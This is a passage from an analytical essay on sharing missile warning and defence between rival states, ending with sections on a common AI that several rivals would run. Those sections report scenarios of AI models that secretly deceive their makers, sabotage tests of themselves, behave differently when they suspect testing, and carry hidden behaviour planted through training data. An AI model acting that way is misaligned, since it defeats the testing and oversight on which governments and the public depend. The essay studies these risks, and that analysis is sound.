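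### Steinbruner's argument for sharing everything

Steinbruner, an American political scientist, thought the JDEC's limits might make it dangerous. Ideally, both countries would share all sensor data immediately and interpret it simultaneously with the same algorithms. They would also be certain that neither could corrupt the system or switch it off to gain an advantage. Both governments would then learn of every missile launch at the same time and with the same precision, leaving as little room for deception or confusion as the technology allowed.

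Every filter, delay or exclusion moves the exchange away from this ideal and gives the recipient more reason for suspicion. Steinbruner admitted that nobody could measure the size of this effect. In normal times a filtered exchange would probably help a little, because officers could easily confirm that no attack was happening. The danger would come during a confrontation, even one no worse than the tensions over Kosovo in 1999. Russia's forces were vulnerable to a surprise attack, so Russian plans relied on retaliating quickly, which left little time to resolve doubts about a warning.

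Suppose that during such a crisis a Russian radar picks up an object and no American report arrives. The American software may have dismissed the object as noise, the report may be late, or Washington may be hiding a launch. Russian officers could not tell which, because they would not know how the American filter worked or which readings it had removed. Steinbruner called a centre that worked well until a crisis "a potential catastrophe waiting to happen".

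A filtered exchange may still be better than none. Without the JDEC, Russian officers would not have expected an American report, but they would also have had one less source to reassure them. A filtered exchange does the most harm if a country comes to depend on it and neglects its own sensors. That was a real possibility for Russia, which was short of money for its satellites.

The main objection to full sharing is secrecy. Steinbruner replied that the two sides could share a sensor's output without revealing how the sensor worked. They would have to disclose their algorithms, but he expected this to improve both sides' software without adding serious risk. He acknowledged that the partners would give up much of their ability to surprise each other, and that the United States would lose more by this than Russia. He still thought the exchange worthwhile because a mistaken Russian launch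 was a greater threat to Americans than the loss of a first-strike option, but this argument will not persuade a government that wants to keep that option.

The two countries also disagreed about how to move gradually towards full sharing. Washington preferred to start with coarse data on all launches and add precision later. According to Steinbruner, some Russian experts wanted detailed data at once, but only for one region that worried both countries, such as Iran. They reasoned that Washington would be more willing to share details about Iranian missiles than about its own. But American satellites work in much the same way over every region, so detailed reports on Iran would also have shown Russia how well the satellites could detect Russian missiles. An earlier plan for a joint missile defence, from 1992, had proposed a much fuller exchange than the JDEC.

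Steinbruner proposes that both sides use the same algorithms. If those algorithms contain a mistake, both countries may make it at once, a risk the essay does not discuss.

### How much a second system adds

Suppose the chance of a missile attack on state A on any given day is one in a million. A's warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. State B runs an equally good system and shares its reports with A. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real chance of an attack.

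Bayes' rule shows how far an alarm should change A's estimate of the danger:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* is the chance of detecting a real attack, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. With the numbers above, the result is about 0.0098, or roughly 1 per cent. Even an alarm from a system that seems extremely reliable is almost certainly false, because attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

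Over 100 million days, for example, there would be 100 attacks. A's system would detect 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. The table shows what happens when A can compare its alarm with a report from B.

| What A's officers see | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from A's system, with no data from B | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Alarms from both, with unrelated errors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
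| Alarms from both, when B's system repeats a tenth of A's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |
| Alarms from both, when the systems always err together | 98 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| An alarm from A's system and silence from B's, with unrelated errors | 1 | 9,999 | About 0.01% |

An alarm from A alone is probably a mistake, but if the two systems' errors are unrelated, a matching alarm from B makes an attack almost certain. If B's system repeats even a tenth of A's false alarms, perhaps because the two share some software, the chance of an attack after both alarms is only 9 per cent. Officers who still assumed that the systems were independent would believe it was 99 per cent.

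Silence from B's system matters more for preventing an accidental war, because A's officers would see it during most false alarms. It lowers the chance that an attack is under way from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Some overlap in the two systems' errors does much less harm here. If B's system repeats a tenth of A's false alarms, it stays silent during the rest, and A's officers can still stand down almost as confidently. If it repeats all of them, it is never silent during a false alarm, and A's officers lose this reassurance.

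The calculation also depends on B being honest. If B were launching the attack, as A may suspect, it would have every reason to leave the attack out of its warning reports. If A is sure B would do so, A learns nothing from the lack of a warning, and the chance of an attack stays at 1 per cent. If A thinks B is as likely to report honestly as to hide the attack, the figure falls only to about 0.5 per cent.

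Distrust matters much more in a crisis. Suppose A's leaders now put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand. A single alarm from A's own system then implies a 91 per cent chance of a real attack. If B's system gave no alarm, that chance would fall to 9 per cent if the system were trusted, but only to 83 per cent if B were as likely to hide an attack as to report it. This supports Steinbruner's view that an exchange has to be safe from manipulation to be useful in a confrontation. The figures for matching errors are a reason not to use identical algorithms. Two states could reduce the conflict between preventing manipulation and avoiding matching errors by sharing raw sensor data and each running its own software on it, since an error in one program would not then automatically appear in the other.

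The effect of the exchange also depends on how A uses the reports. The Congressional Budget Office cites research by Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, suggesting that extra warning systems may create additional ways to fail. In the example, if A goes on alert whenever either system raises an alarm, it will have nearly 20,000 false alerts in 100 million days instead of 10,000. If it waits for both, it will have only one false alert when the errors are unrelated, but it will miss about two attacks in a hundred instead of one. A military that fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm may prefer to act on either alarm, in which case the exchange would make its alerts more frequent.

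### Launch notifications after New START

Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile. *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* (Maloney, 2024) explains that the two governments send these notices through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

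New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Liang reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026) that Washington had not responded to a Russian offer to keep to the limits informally. The launch notices continued because the 1988 agreement does not depend on the treaty. Russia's foreign ministry confirmed in August 2026 that Russia still sends the notices to the United States on a reciprocal basis, according to RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026).

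The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) lists other arrangements that are also still in operation: agreements between Russia and China and between India and Pakistan, and the Hague Code of Conduct, through which 145 countries can send each other launch notices. The code, which China has not joined, includes far more countries than the 1988 agreement but is less demanding. It sets no deadline for notices and does not firmly define which missiles and space rockets it covers.

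China and the United States have no agreement of their own. In September 2024 China gave Washington 24 hours' notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and a Pentagon spokesperson welcomed this as a step towards reducing misperception. But when a Chinese submarine launched a missile into the Pacific on 6 July 2026, a State Department official complained that the notice came only a few hours beforehand and contained too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026).

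The following month the United States and 40 other countries called on all states to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. They asked for the general class of missile, the time window, the launch area and the planned direction (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, 2026). China's ambassador rejected the appeal as political and said that having given some notices voluntarily did not oblige China to give more. An editorial from the Chinese newspaper Global Times cited analysts who suspected that Washington wanted longer notice to probe China's nuclear secrets (People's Daily Online, *Whom do 41 countries think they are scaring?*, 2026).

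The suspicion has some basis, because a full day's warning could give the United States time to move ships and aircraft into position to study the test. The requested facts themselves would reveal little that satellites could not see after launch. The United States accepts the same risk when it notifies Russia of its own tests, because it receives Russian notices in return.

China has already accepted binding launch notification in a 2009 agreement with Russia, extended in 2020 for ten years. That agreement covers missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres fired towards the other country. Maloney proposes that the United States offer China a similar agreement covering all launches of missiles above that range, and that it keep the talks separate from any limits on China's arsenal. Keeping the talks separate would remove one Chinese objection, since China has traditionally refused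 arms control talks until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their own arsenals.

Notices carry risks even when they reach the right officers, as the Norwegian one of 1995 did not. A government could use a notice to disguise a real attack, though only a small one, because it cannot pass off hundreds of missiles as a test. Once notices become routine, an unannounced launch looks more suspicious. That gives governments a reason to announce every test, but it would make a forgotten or late notice more dangerous.

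When the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November 2026, Xi Jinping's own statement did not repeat the demand for deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Disputes over other issues have often stopped such talks. China declined to follow up a November 2023 meeting on nuclear arms control because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, and Washington broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. The United States and Russia have kept notifying each other of launches despite that war, probably because the notices require no joint construction and reveal almost nothing about either country's sensors.

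## Sharing interceptors and the decision to fire

A government that depends on a rival's interceptors could lose a city if the rival proves unreliable, while one that only sends launch notices would lose very little. American leaders discussed sharing missile defences with Moscow in the mid-1980s, in 1992 and again from 2010, without success. NATO doubted that Russia would fire when it should, and Moscow feared that the real purpose of an American shield was to protect the United States after an attack on Russia.

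### Why a shield can look like preparation for an attack

Suppose state B has 1,000 nuclear warheads, and state A builds a shield over its cities that can stop 100 of them. If B attacks first, 900 warheads get through, so the shield hardly helps A. But if A attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of B's warheads on the ground, B can retaliate with only 100, and the shield can stop them all. The shield is therefore far more useful to A if A strikes first than if B does.

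After a first strike by A, the number of B's warheads that reach A is:

N × s − k

Here *N* is the size of B's arsenal, *s* is the share that survives the strike, and *k* is the number A can shoot down. To restore its capacity to retaliate to what it was before A built the shield, B would need another 1,000 warheads, because only a tenth of them would survive. B could also raise *s* by putting missiles on submarines or trucks. Its quickest remedy might be to launch as soon as its sensors indicate an attack. Nearly all its warheads would then escape destruction, but its leaders would have almost no time to check whether the alarm was false. A shield can therefore make an accidental war more likely even if A never intends to attack.

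Savelyev (1992), in *Toward U.S.-Russian Strategic Defense*, a Heritage Foundation paper, rejected the argument that defences encourage first strikes. An attacker needs at least two warheads for each missile silo, so after deep cuts in nuclear weapons it would have to use most of its arsenal to disarm the other side. If the other side also had defences, more of its missiles would survive. In the example, a shield that saved another 100 of B's warheads would leave B with 200, and 100 of them would reach A.

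This works if B's shield covers its missile bases. A shield over B's cities would not save any missiles, so whichever country struck first could hope to escape retaliation.

### Reagan's offer

President Ronald Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) in 1983 to find out whether the United States could stop ballistic missiles, partly with weapons in space. In November 1985 he met Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva and offered to share the technology if it worked. The U.S. State Department's *Cold War*, a declassified record of their session on 19 November, gives his terms. Neither country would deploy a shield before the other, and both would cut their offensive weapons so that neither gained a first-strike advantage. Soviet scientists could visit American laboratories to see what researchers were building.

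At Reykjavik the following October, Reagan offered to immediately sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of defence as the two countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. He did not offer joint control, so each government would have commanded its own shield.

The cuts in missiles were essential to this plan. If A and B both had city shields and kept 1,000 warheads each, both would still have a reason to strike first. With 100 warheads each, neither could get any past the other's shield. But a country that had secretly kept 50 more could then hit the other without retaliation, so the plan depended on strict inspection. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, asked why anyone would need a shield if the two countries could eliminate nuclear weapons and make sure nobody else had them. When Gorbachev raised the same objection, Reagan replied that countries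 had kept their gas masks after banning chemical weapons.

Gorbachev told Reagan in Geneva that a shield made sense only as a defence against retaliation. The next day, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 20 November, he said the Soviet Union had to plan for the worst case, including an American first strike. He also doubted that the United States would share SDI research, since it did not share its most advanced technology even with its allies. In Reykjavik he added that Washington would not let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment or "even milk factories". The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 11 October 1986 records his view that sharing SDI would take "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev replied that he did not think Reagan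 knew what the project contained.

Georgy Korniyenko, Shevardnadze's deputy, pointed out that the shield would take many years to develop and that a later president might refuse to share it, however sincere Reagan was. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, admitted that no administration could bind the next. But he argued that the record was encouraging, because the two countries had kept observing an arms agreement after it expired, presumably the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I. Six months later Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations.

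Reagan was no more willing than Gorbachev to rely on promises. When Gorbachev asked why Reagan would not believe that the Soviet Union would never attack, Reagan answered that no leader could ask Americans to rely on personal faith instead of sound defence. Gorbachev could have made the same objection to Reagan's promise to share missile defences.

He also objected to the automation that SDI would require. He said in Geneva that with seven layers of defence in space, computers would make the important decisions while political leaders sat in bunkers, and that this might start a process nobody could control. Sharing the technology would not have resolved this objection, because there would then have been two such systems.

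The Reykjavik talks broke down over Gorbachev's demand that the United States confine SDI to the laboratory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan's Parting Shot*. During the overnight negotiations, a Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, said that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust". In *The Reykjavik File*, Savranskaya and Blanton (2006) think that if Gorbachev had accepted the offer to share, Reagan would have faced fierce opposition from the American military and foreign-policy establishment but would also have had overwhelming public support for a deal. According to the National Security Archive (2005), Jack Matlock, an American diplomat who attended both summits, believed Gorbachev had made a "strategic error" in Geneva by not pressing for a written commitment.

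Gorbachev had little to lose by asking for a treaty, and the response would have shown whether Washington was serious about sharing. A treaty would not have answered Korniyenko's objection, since a later president could have withdrawn from it too.

### The Global Protection System

In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush narrowed SDI's aim to stopping a few missiles launched by accident or without authority. That August, during a failed coup in Moscow, it was unclear for several days who controlled the Soviet nuclear forces. Bush then proposed cooperation on limited defences. *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (Podvig, 2000) explains that Soviet leaders had always rejected such proposals, but this time Gorbachev agreed to talk and suggested joint early-warning systems. In January 1992 the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told the United Nations Security Council that Russia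 was ready to develop and jointly operate a global defence system in place of SDI.

On 17 June 1992, Bush and Yeltsin (1992) issued a joint statement on a Global Protection System against limited missile attacks. They set up a high-level group to explore an early-warning centre, cooperation on defence technology, and a legal basis for the system, including possible changes to existing treaties. They did not settle who would give the order to fire. Savelyev described one approach, close to the official Russian position, in which the two countries would command the defences jointly and neither could run a major programme alone.

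The main legal obstacle was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which banned nationwide defences and allowed each country one site with 100 interceptors. Grigory Berdennikov, a senior official in the Russian foreign ministry, argued that the treaty restricted only national defences and therefore permitted a joint one. Savelyev thought it dishonest to ignore the treaty in this way and wanted both countries to abandon it openly.

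The high-level group met that September to discuss an American proposal that would have removed most of the treaty's limits and allowed defences in space after ten years. Podvig notes that the proposal contained no cooperative measures, so Russia probably did not like it. Russian arms manufacturers had lost their state funding and hoped for American contracts, but they never got any, partly because the United States had little interest in their technology and partly because neither government was ready for the bureaucratic work. Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, decided to keep the ABM Treaty, and shifted the American programme towards defences against shorter-range missiles.

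The United States and Russia moved from the legal work to talks on which defences the ABM Treaty allowed. Long-range warheads travel faster than short-range ones, so the United States proposed to allow any defence that nobody had tested against a target faster than five kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to limit the speed of the interceptors to three kilometres a second. In 1997 the two countries agreed on slower interceptors, but not on faster ones or space-based sensors. In 1998 they revived the early-warning centre as the plan for the Joint Data Exchange Center.

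Speed limits addressed the first-strike problem more directly than Reagan's offer had, because they would have restricted how many long-range warheads a shield could stop. The Arms Control Association's *The Demise of the ABM Treaty* recounts how the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002. After that, no treaty prevented the United States and Russia from building a joint shield, but Russia had also lost its legal protection against an American one.

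### Who would fire: the NATO-Russia talks

NATO leaders decided in Lisbon in November 2010 to defend the alliance's European territory against missiles, mainly with American equipment, and invited Russia to cooperate. They did not name an enemy, which satisfied Turkey, but many of them had Iran in mind. Golan-Vilella (2010) reported in *NATO Approves Expanded Missile Defense* that the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, wanted Russia either to participate as an equal, exchanging information and taking responsibility for particular areas, or not to take part.

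Medvedev proposed one joint system divided into sectors. Russia Beyond the Headlines' *Missile Defense* (2011) explains that Russia would intercept missiles flying towards Europe from the east and south-east, and NATO members would intercept those flying towards Russia from the west. NATO wanted two independent systems that exchanged data.

Suppose a country in the Middle East launches a missile that crosses southern Russia on its way to a NATO member. The flight might last about 15 minutes. American or Russian satellites would detect the launch, and Russian radars in the south might be the first to track the missile. Under Medvedev's plan, it would be in Russia's sector, so Russia would have to shoot it down. Russian officers might miss, or they might hold fire because they thought the object was a satellite launcher or because their government was in a dispute with the target country. NATO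 might then have no interceptor in position to stop it.

NATO's plan would have sent the Russian radar data to NATO commanders, who would have fired their own interceptors. If Russia had refused to share the data, interception would have been harder, but NATO commanders would still have decided whether to fire.

The sectors would also have divided the work unevenly. Few countries outside NATO could have fired a missile at Russia from the west, so NATO's promise would have given Russia little protection unless it covered missiles launched by NATO members.

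In a June 2011 speech, *NATO*, the alliance's secretary general rejected a single system because NATO could not "outsource" its collective defence to a non-member (Rasmussen, 2011). Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty requires members to help any ally that suffers an armed attack. The following month, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, conceded that the two sides would not agree on sectors, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia admits no chance of sectoral missile defense with NATO* (2011). NATO also had reason to refuse because Russia's military doctrine listed the alliance as a primary threat.

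Article 5 is a good argument against leaving part of NATO's defence entirely to Russia, but a weaker one against letting Russian interceptors take the first shot while NATO keeps its own in reserve. Rasmussen did suggest two joint centres, one for sharing warning data and assessments and one for coordinating responses.

Neither centre would have removed Russia's main worry. According to *NATO−Russia Relations and Missile Defense* (Zyga, 2012), Moscow reasoned that Iran did not threaten the United States or its European allies, so the shield could only be aimed at Russia. Moscow worried most about the more advanced interceptors that the United States planned to deploy from about 2018, and demanded a legally binding pledge that the shield would not weaken its nuclear deterrent. Rasmussen offered an agreement that the two systems would not undermine the strategic balance, but thought Russia's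 best guarantee was to be connected to the system. Russian officers would then have been able to see what the shield was doing, but not to stop it.

A binding pledge might not have lasted either. Zyga points out that governments can abandon legally binding agreements, and the United States had already left the ABM Treaty. In March 2013 the United States cancelled the last phase of its European plan, which included the interceptors that Russia feared most, but Russia still wanted its guarantee. NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

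### The retired officers' design

While the governments were deadlocked, a working group of former officials and officers worked on a compromise for the Euro-Atlantic Security Initiative (EASI), a project of the Carnegie Endowment in Washington. Carnegie's *Missile Defense*, from February 2012, credits the technical design to a former director of the American Missile Defense Agency and a former chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces. Trey Obering and Viktor Esin, who had held these posts, were members of the group.

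In this design, each side's satellites and radars would still report to its own commanders, but each side would also send filtered data in real time to joint centres in Warsaw and Moscow, which already hosted an exchange on air traffic. Officers from both sides would combine the data and send the resulting picture to both commands. Interceptors would stay under national control. The partners could agree in advance that a country would shoot down missiles crossing its territory towards another partner, but every country would remain responsible for its own defence.

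The three plans would have handled the missile over southern Russia differently:

| Plan | What happens to the warning data | Who must fire | If Russia does not fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's sectors | The joint system uses data from both sides | Russia | The target may have no defence |
| NATO's two systems | Each side sends data to the other | NATO | NATO fires as planned |
| EASI design | Joint centres combine filtered data | NATO, and also Russia if it has agreed to | NATO's interceptors can still try |

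EASI's design answered NATO's objection, because no ally would have to depend on Russia alone. The partners also did not have to fear the same country. Stephen Hadley, an American co-chairman of the group, told reporters that Russians were sceptical about the Iranian threat but very worried about Pakistan's missiles, according to The Moscow Times' *experts say missile defense cooperation a possibility*.

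But the group dealt only with missiles that fly up to 4,500 kilometres, and left long-range missiles and the last phase of the American plan for later. It hoped that cooperating on the easier problem would build enough trust to tackle the harder one. Russia's deterrent depended on long-range missiles, so Moscow would have had to cooperate first and wait for an answer to its main objection. Because the data would have been filtered, each side would also have had the same reason for suspicion that Steinbruner saw in the Joint Data Exchange Center.

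A more complete form of sharing would give both governments a veto over firing. If A attacked first and destroyed most of B's missiles, B's officers could refuse to let the shield stop the missiles B fired back. But they could also refuse if B attacked first, so the shield could defend the partners only against other countries, not against each other. The veto would reassure B only if A could not seize control of the interceptors, which might be hard to guarantee if they stood on A's territory or A had built them. Limits on the number, speed and location of interceptors could reassure B without a joint command, as long as B could verify that A kept to them.

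### Golden Dome

Russia and China now make the first-strike argument against Golden Dome. President Trump gave details of the system in May 2025, focusing on space-based interceptors that would hit missiles soon after launch. Liang reported that Trump expected the system to cost $175 billion and take three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that space-based interceptors would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, based on earlier plans for a defence against one or two North Korean missiles. The United States also plans to expand its ground-based interceptors, sensors and command systems, according to The Standard.

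NATO told Russia in 2011 that its missile shield was for threats from elsewhere, but Golden Dome has a wider purpose. In their joint statement of 8 May 2025, China and Russia objected that it was meant to stop even the missiles of countries "equal or similar in strength" to the United States (quoted in TASS, *Russia, China believe that Golden Dome program is destabilizing*, 2025). They also warned that the United States might carry out a first strike with precise conventional weapons, alone or together with nuclear ones.

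Russian officials had similar fears in the 1990s, after watching the United States use precision weapons in the Persian Gulf and Kosovo. The Arms Control Association's *Unfinished Business* reports that they thought looser limits on missile defence would expose Russia to blackmail or "decapitation", a sudden strike on its leaders. Wang's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability* reports that the two countries repeated their criticism of Golden Dome in May 2026, days after Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi Jinping to seek a stable relationship.

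Many American critics think Golden Dome will not work well. Senator Angus King told defence officials that the "economics don't work" against an attack with hundreds or thousands of missiles. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) warns that the shield could start an arms race without providing the protection it promises. Lamb and Grego's *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (2026) also opposes it.

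A shield can be both ineffective and dangerous, as in the example of A and B. Gorbachev made much the same criticisms of SDI, although his scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply with decoys and extra warheads. China has more reason to worry than Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. Both countries need years to build missiles, so they have to respond to what Golden Dome might become before they know how well it works.

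None of this shows that Washington is planning a first strike. China and Russia have missile defences of their own. Russia has interceptors around Moscow, and China has tested one against an intermediate-range target, though neither has announced plans for a large shield over its whole territory. By October 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) was describing the American programme's purpose in more limited terms. A smaller shield would be less useful after a first strike, but foreign planners will judge it by the number and position of its interceptors, whatever its stated purpose.

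Joint control would be especially hard for the interceptors in space. They have to reach a missile while its engines are still burning, and a long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes after launch. Software would therefore have to apply rules the partners had agreed beforehand, which would give computers much of the power that Gorbachev had objected to in Geneva.

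## One AI run by several rivals

Two rivals that let software fire their interceptors could each write their own program or both rely on a common AI. The three proposals closest to a common AI are for AI in general, but a shared missile-warning system would raise the same questions: who trains the model, who holds it, what it may do, and what happens when a member leaves.

### Three proposals

All three proposals respond to the fear that one country might gain a decisive lead in AI. Their shared background is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state that tried to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missile strikes on its data centres.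 Supporters expect this standoff to arise by itself, because data centres are easy to damage. They want governments to make it more predictable by announcing in advance how they would respond, and possibly by installing off-switches under joint control.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 plan, would formalise this standoff through an international organisation. It would gather most of the world's advanced AI chips in one or a few monitored sites, and nobody could train the most powerful models anywhere else. The organisation would hold the models and let member states run them for approved purposes under its monitoring. It would itself use advanced AI for only a few tasks, such as making later models safe and strengthening defences, including military technologies that favour the defender.

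A country that broke the rules would first lose access to the best models and, in the most serious cases, to general computing power. If it kept its chips and carried on alone, about 30 per cent of the members could switch the chips off remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack the data centre, which is why the plan puts data centres far from cities.

These penalties suit a laboratory better than a warning system. Losing access to a laboratory would set a state back over months, but losing missile warning would immediately leave it unable to see an attack coming, probably in the middle of the dispute that had made it leave. It would also have good reason to fear an attack, since the plan includes a threat of missile strikes.

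The case for "mutually assured cooperation" is much less detailed. It argues that people may recognise a decisive AI capability only in hindsight, so a country that fears permanent subordination may attack early, perhaps with nuclear weapons. It proposes a shared programme under multilateral oversight to remove that motive, which countries would build up in increasingly demanding steps. The programme would presumably train and hold the model, but the proposal does not explain what the model could do or how a member could leave. The pause it recommends during disputes would be awkward for a warning system, because governments need warnings most then.

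The most detailed account of an AI shared by rivals is *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues written as fiction with two endings. In both, the United States and China replace their most powerful AIs with a joint successor called Consensus-1.

In one ending, the United States slows down to make its AI safe. By July 2028 the American AI is trustworthy but the Chinese AI is secretly untrustworthy, and together they design a new AI, Consensus-1. Its first duty is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, and no later order or retraining can override this. The two AIs design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and each country gradually installs them in its own data centres while international monitors check its progress. Each government therefore has copies of Consensus-1 on its own territory but cannot make them break the treaty. Once most chips on both sides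 run Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack would first have to overcome much of its own computing infrastructure.

An appendix considers a country that backs out when the replacement is 30 per cent complete. If both countries started with 100 units of computing power, the defector would still control 70. It would face the other country's 100 units plus the 30 of its own that now enforce the treaty, or 130 in total. Backing out is less risky for a much stronger country. In *AI 2027*, the American AI company has five times the computing power of its Chinese rival in December 2027. With 500 units against 100, the United States could back out at 30 per cent and still have 350 units against 250. By this crude count, the treaty would not restrain it until it had replaced 40 per cent of its chips. As a partial answer, the story says the two countries can replace the most important chips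 first.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build a treaty-keeping AI today. They expect it to become easy once researchers can reliably make a highly capable AI follow a written specification, since a treaty could then serve as the specification. This leaves open what the treaty should require the AI to do when a missile may be on its way.

### Who decides when to fire

Even close allies have not answered that question. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has made its members' autonomous weapons compatible without settling who may authorise them to kill. Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejects lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control. American policy permits them subject to "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard Washington deliberately keeps flexible. Australia's coalition partners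 use three different official formulations, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Suppose one ally's sensors find a target, another ally's drone destroys it, and the first ally's rules would have forbidden the strike. Oktenli identifies three parties that might be blamed: the state that owned the drone, the state that supplied the data, and the commander who set up the network. NATO has not decided in advance which of them is to blame. A commander cannot decide at the time either, because the allies adopted autonomous weapons to act faster than a commander can.

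Oktenli proposes that each state declare a machine-readable threshold for using force. The shared system would apply the most restrictive threshold and record which one it used. The allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises.

A missile case shows how this rule compares with voting. States A, B and C rely on a common AI that controls interceptors. An object is falling towards a city in A, and the AI estimates a 60 per cent chance that it is a warhead. How certain each state wants to be before firing depends on which mistake would cost it more. If *L* is the loss from letting a real warhead through, *K* is the loss from firing at something harmless, and the interceptor never misses, a state should want to fire when the chance of a warhead, *p*, satisfies

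p > K ÷ (K + L)

A's city is at stake, so A might consider letting a warhead through four times as bad as a needless launch. It would then fire if the chance that the object is a warhead were above 20 per cent. B is in no danger from the object, but the interceptor would fly towards B's border and might alarm its forces. If B considers a needless launch four times as bad as a hit on A's city, its threshold is 80 per cent. C considers the two mistakes equally bad, so its threshold is 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the threatened state would probably want a lower threshold than its rivals, because none of them values another's cities as highly as its own.

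| Rule | What decides the case | Does the AI fire? | How a hostile member could abuse the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | B refuses | No | Refuse, or fail to answer |
| Majority | A and C outvote B | Yes | Join with another member to leave the third undefended |
| Most restrictive threshold | B's 80 per cent | No | Declare a threshold that no warning could reach |

Unanimity and the most restrictive threshold give the same result because B's declared 80 per cent is, in effect, a vote cast in advance. In practice, though, unanimity would require the AI to get three answers within minutes, and a broken telephone line would block action as a veto would. With declared thresholds the AI could act at once, and B could not change its position after seeing who was under attack.

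Oktenli's rule suits allies because it stops a permissive member from drawing a cautious one into a strike. But it assumes that holding fire is safe, and A could lose a city that way. B could also declare a threshold of 100 per cent, call it caution, and gain the veto that makes joint interceptors useless against a partner's attack. The problem would be smaller if the common AI only identified objects and each state kept its own interceptors.

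Majority voting saves A's city here, but a system that B partly owned would have fired towards B's border against its wishes. With only two members, a majority is the same as unanimity. The 30 per cent rule for off-switches in the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy has a similar weakness in small groups. It is meant to let a minority stop dangerous behaviour without giving any single state that power, but with three members and equal votes, one state already holds 33 per cent of the vote. An unjustified stop that would waste time in a laboratory would turn off the shield during an attack.

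The partners could also agree to use the threatened state's threshold. A's 20 per cent would then apply and the interceptors would fire, as they would have if A had run its own defence.

Publishing the thresholds creates another problem. In Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), Oktenli warns that a rival could study how different allies' machines respond and choose provocations that only some of them would answer. An ally's weapon might also fire first and leave the United States with an escalation it did not choose. Oktenli still recommends that allies publish their rules, along with a common, tested procedure for halting any member's machines, so that coalition commanders know what to expect. But when rivals share a system, the possible attacker is also a member. B would know that the AI holds fire below 80 per cent and could disguise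 its missiles just well enough to stay under that figure.

### Hidden behaviour

B might prefer to tamper with the model so that it overlooks B's missiles. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke et al., 2026) adds to the evidence that someone who can influence a model's training data can give it hidden behaviour. Governments would normally test the model for such behaviour before relying on it. But the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested. A model that behaves well in tests may therefore behave differently in use, and no test can fully reproduce a missile attack.

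*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, describes how rivals might argue about this. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that China's AI is probably deceiving its makers, and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They agree instead to run American-designed tests in their own data centres, with older AIs building and running the tests, and the results are good. The Americans then suggest that the AI being tested sabotaged the tests, since it has been handling security at those data centres. Real rivals would face the same problem, because a state learns little from a test its rival controls, and the rival may give away secrets by handing over control.

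A common AI would partly avoid this quarrel, because each government could test the same model at home. But if both tests missed the same fault, there would be no other model to reveal it. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, where neither country slows down, both national AIs are untrustworthy by 2029. They design Consensus-1 as a compromise between their goals, and it "inherits the distorted values of both parents, and has no rival". Both governments welcome it as a peace agreement, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone. The ending depends on AIs much more capable than people, but a simpler version of the problem would affect an ordinary warning model. Building a model jointly helps only if at least one builder, human or machine, is honest and able to spot what the other has done.

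### How often different models make the same mistake

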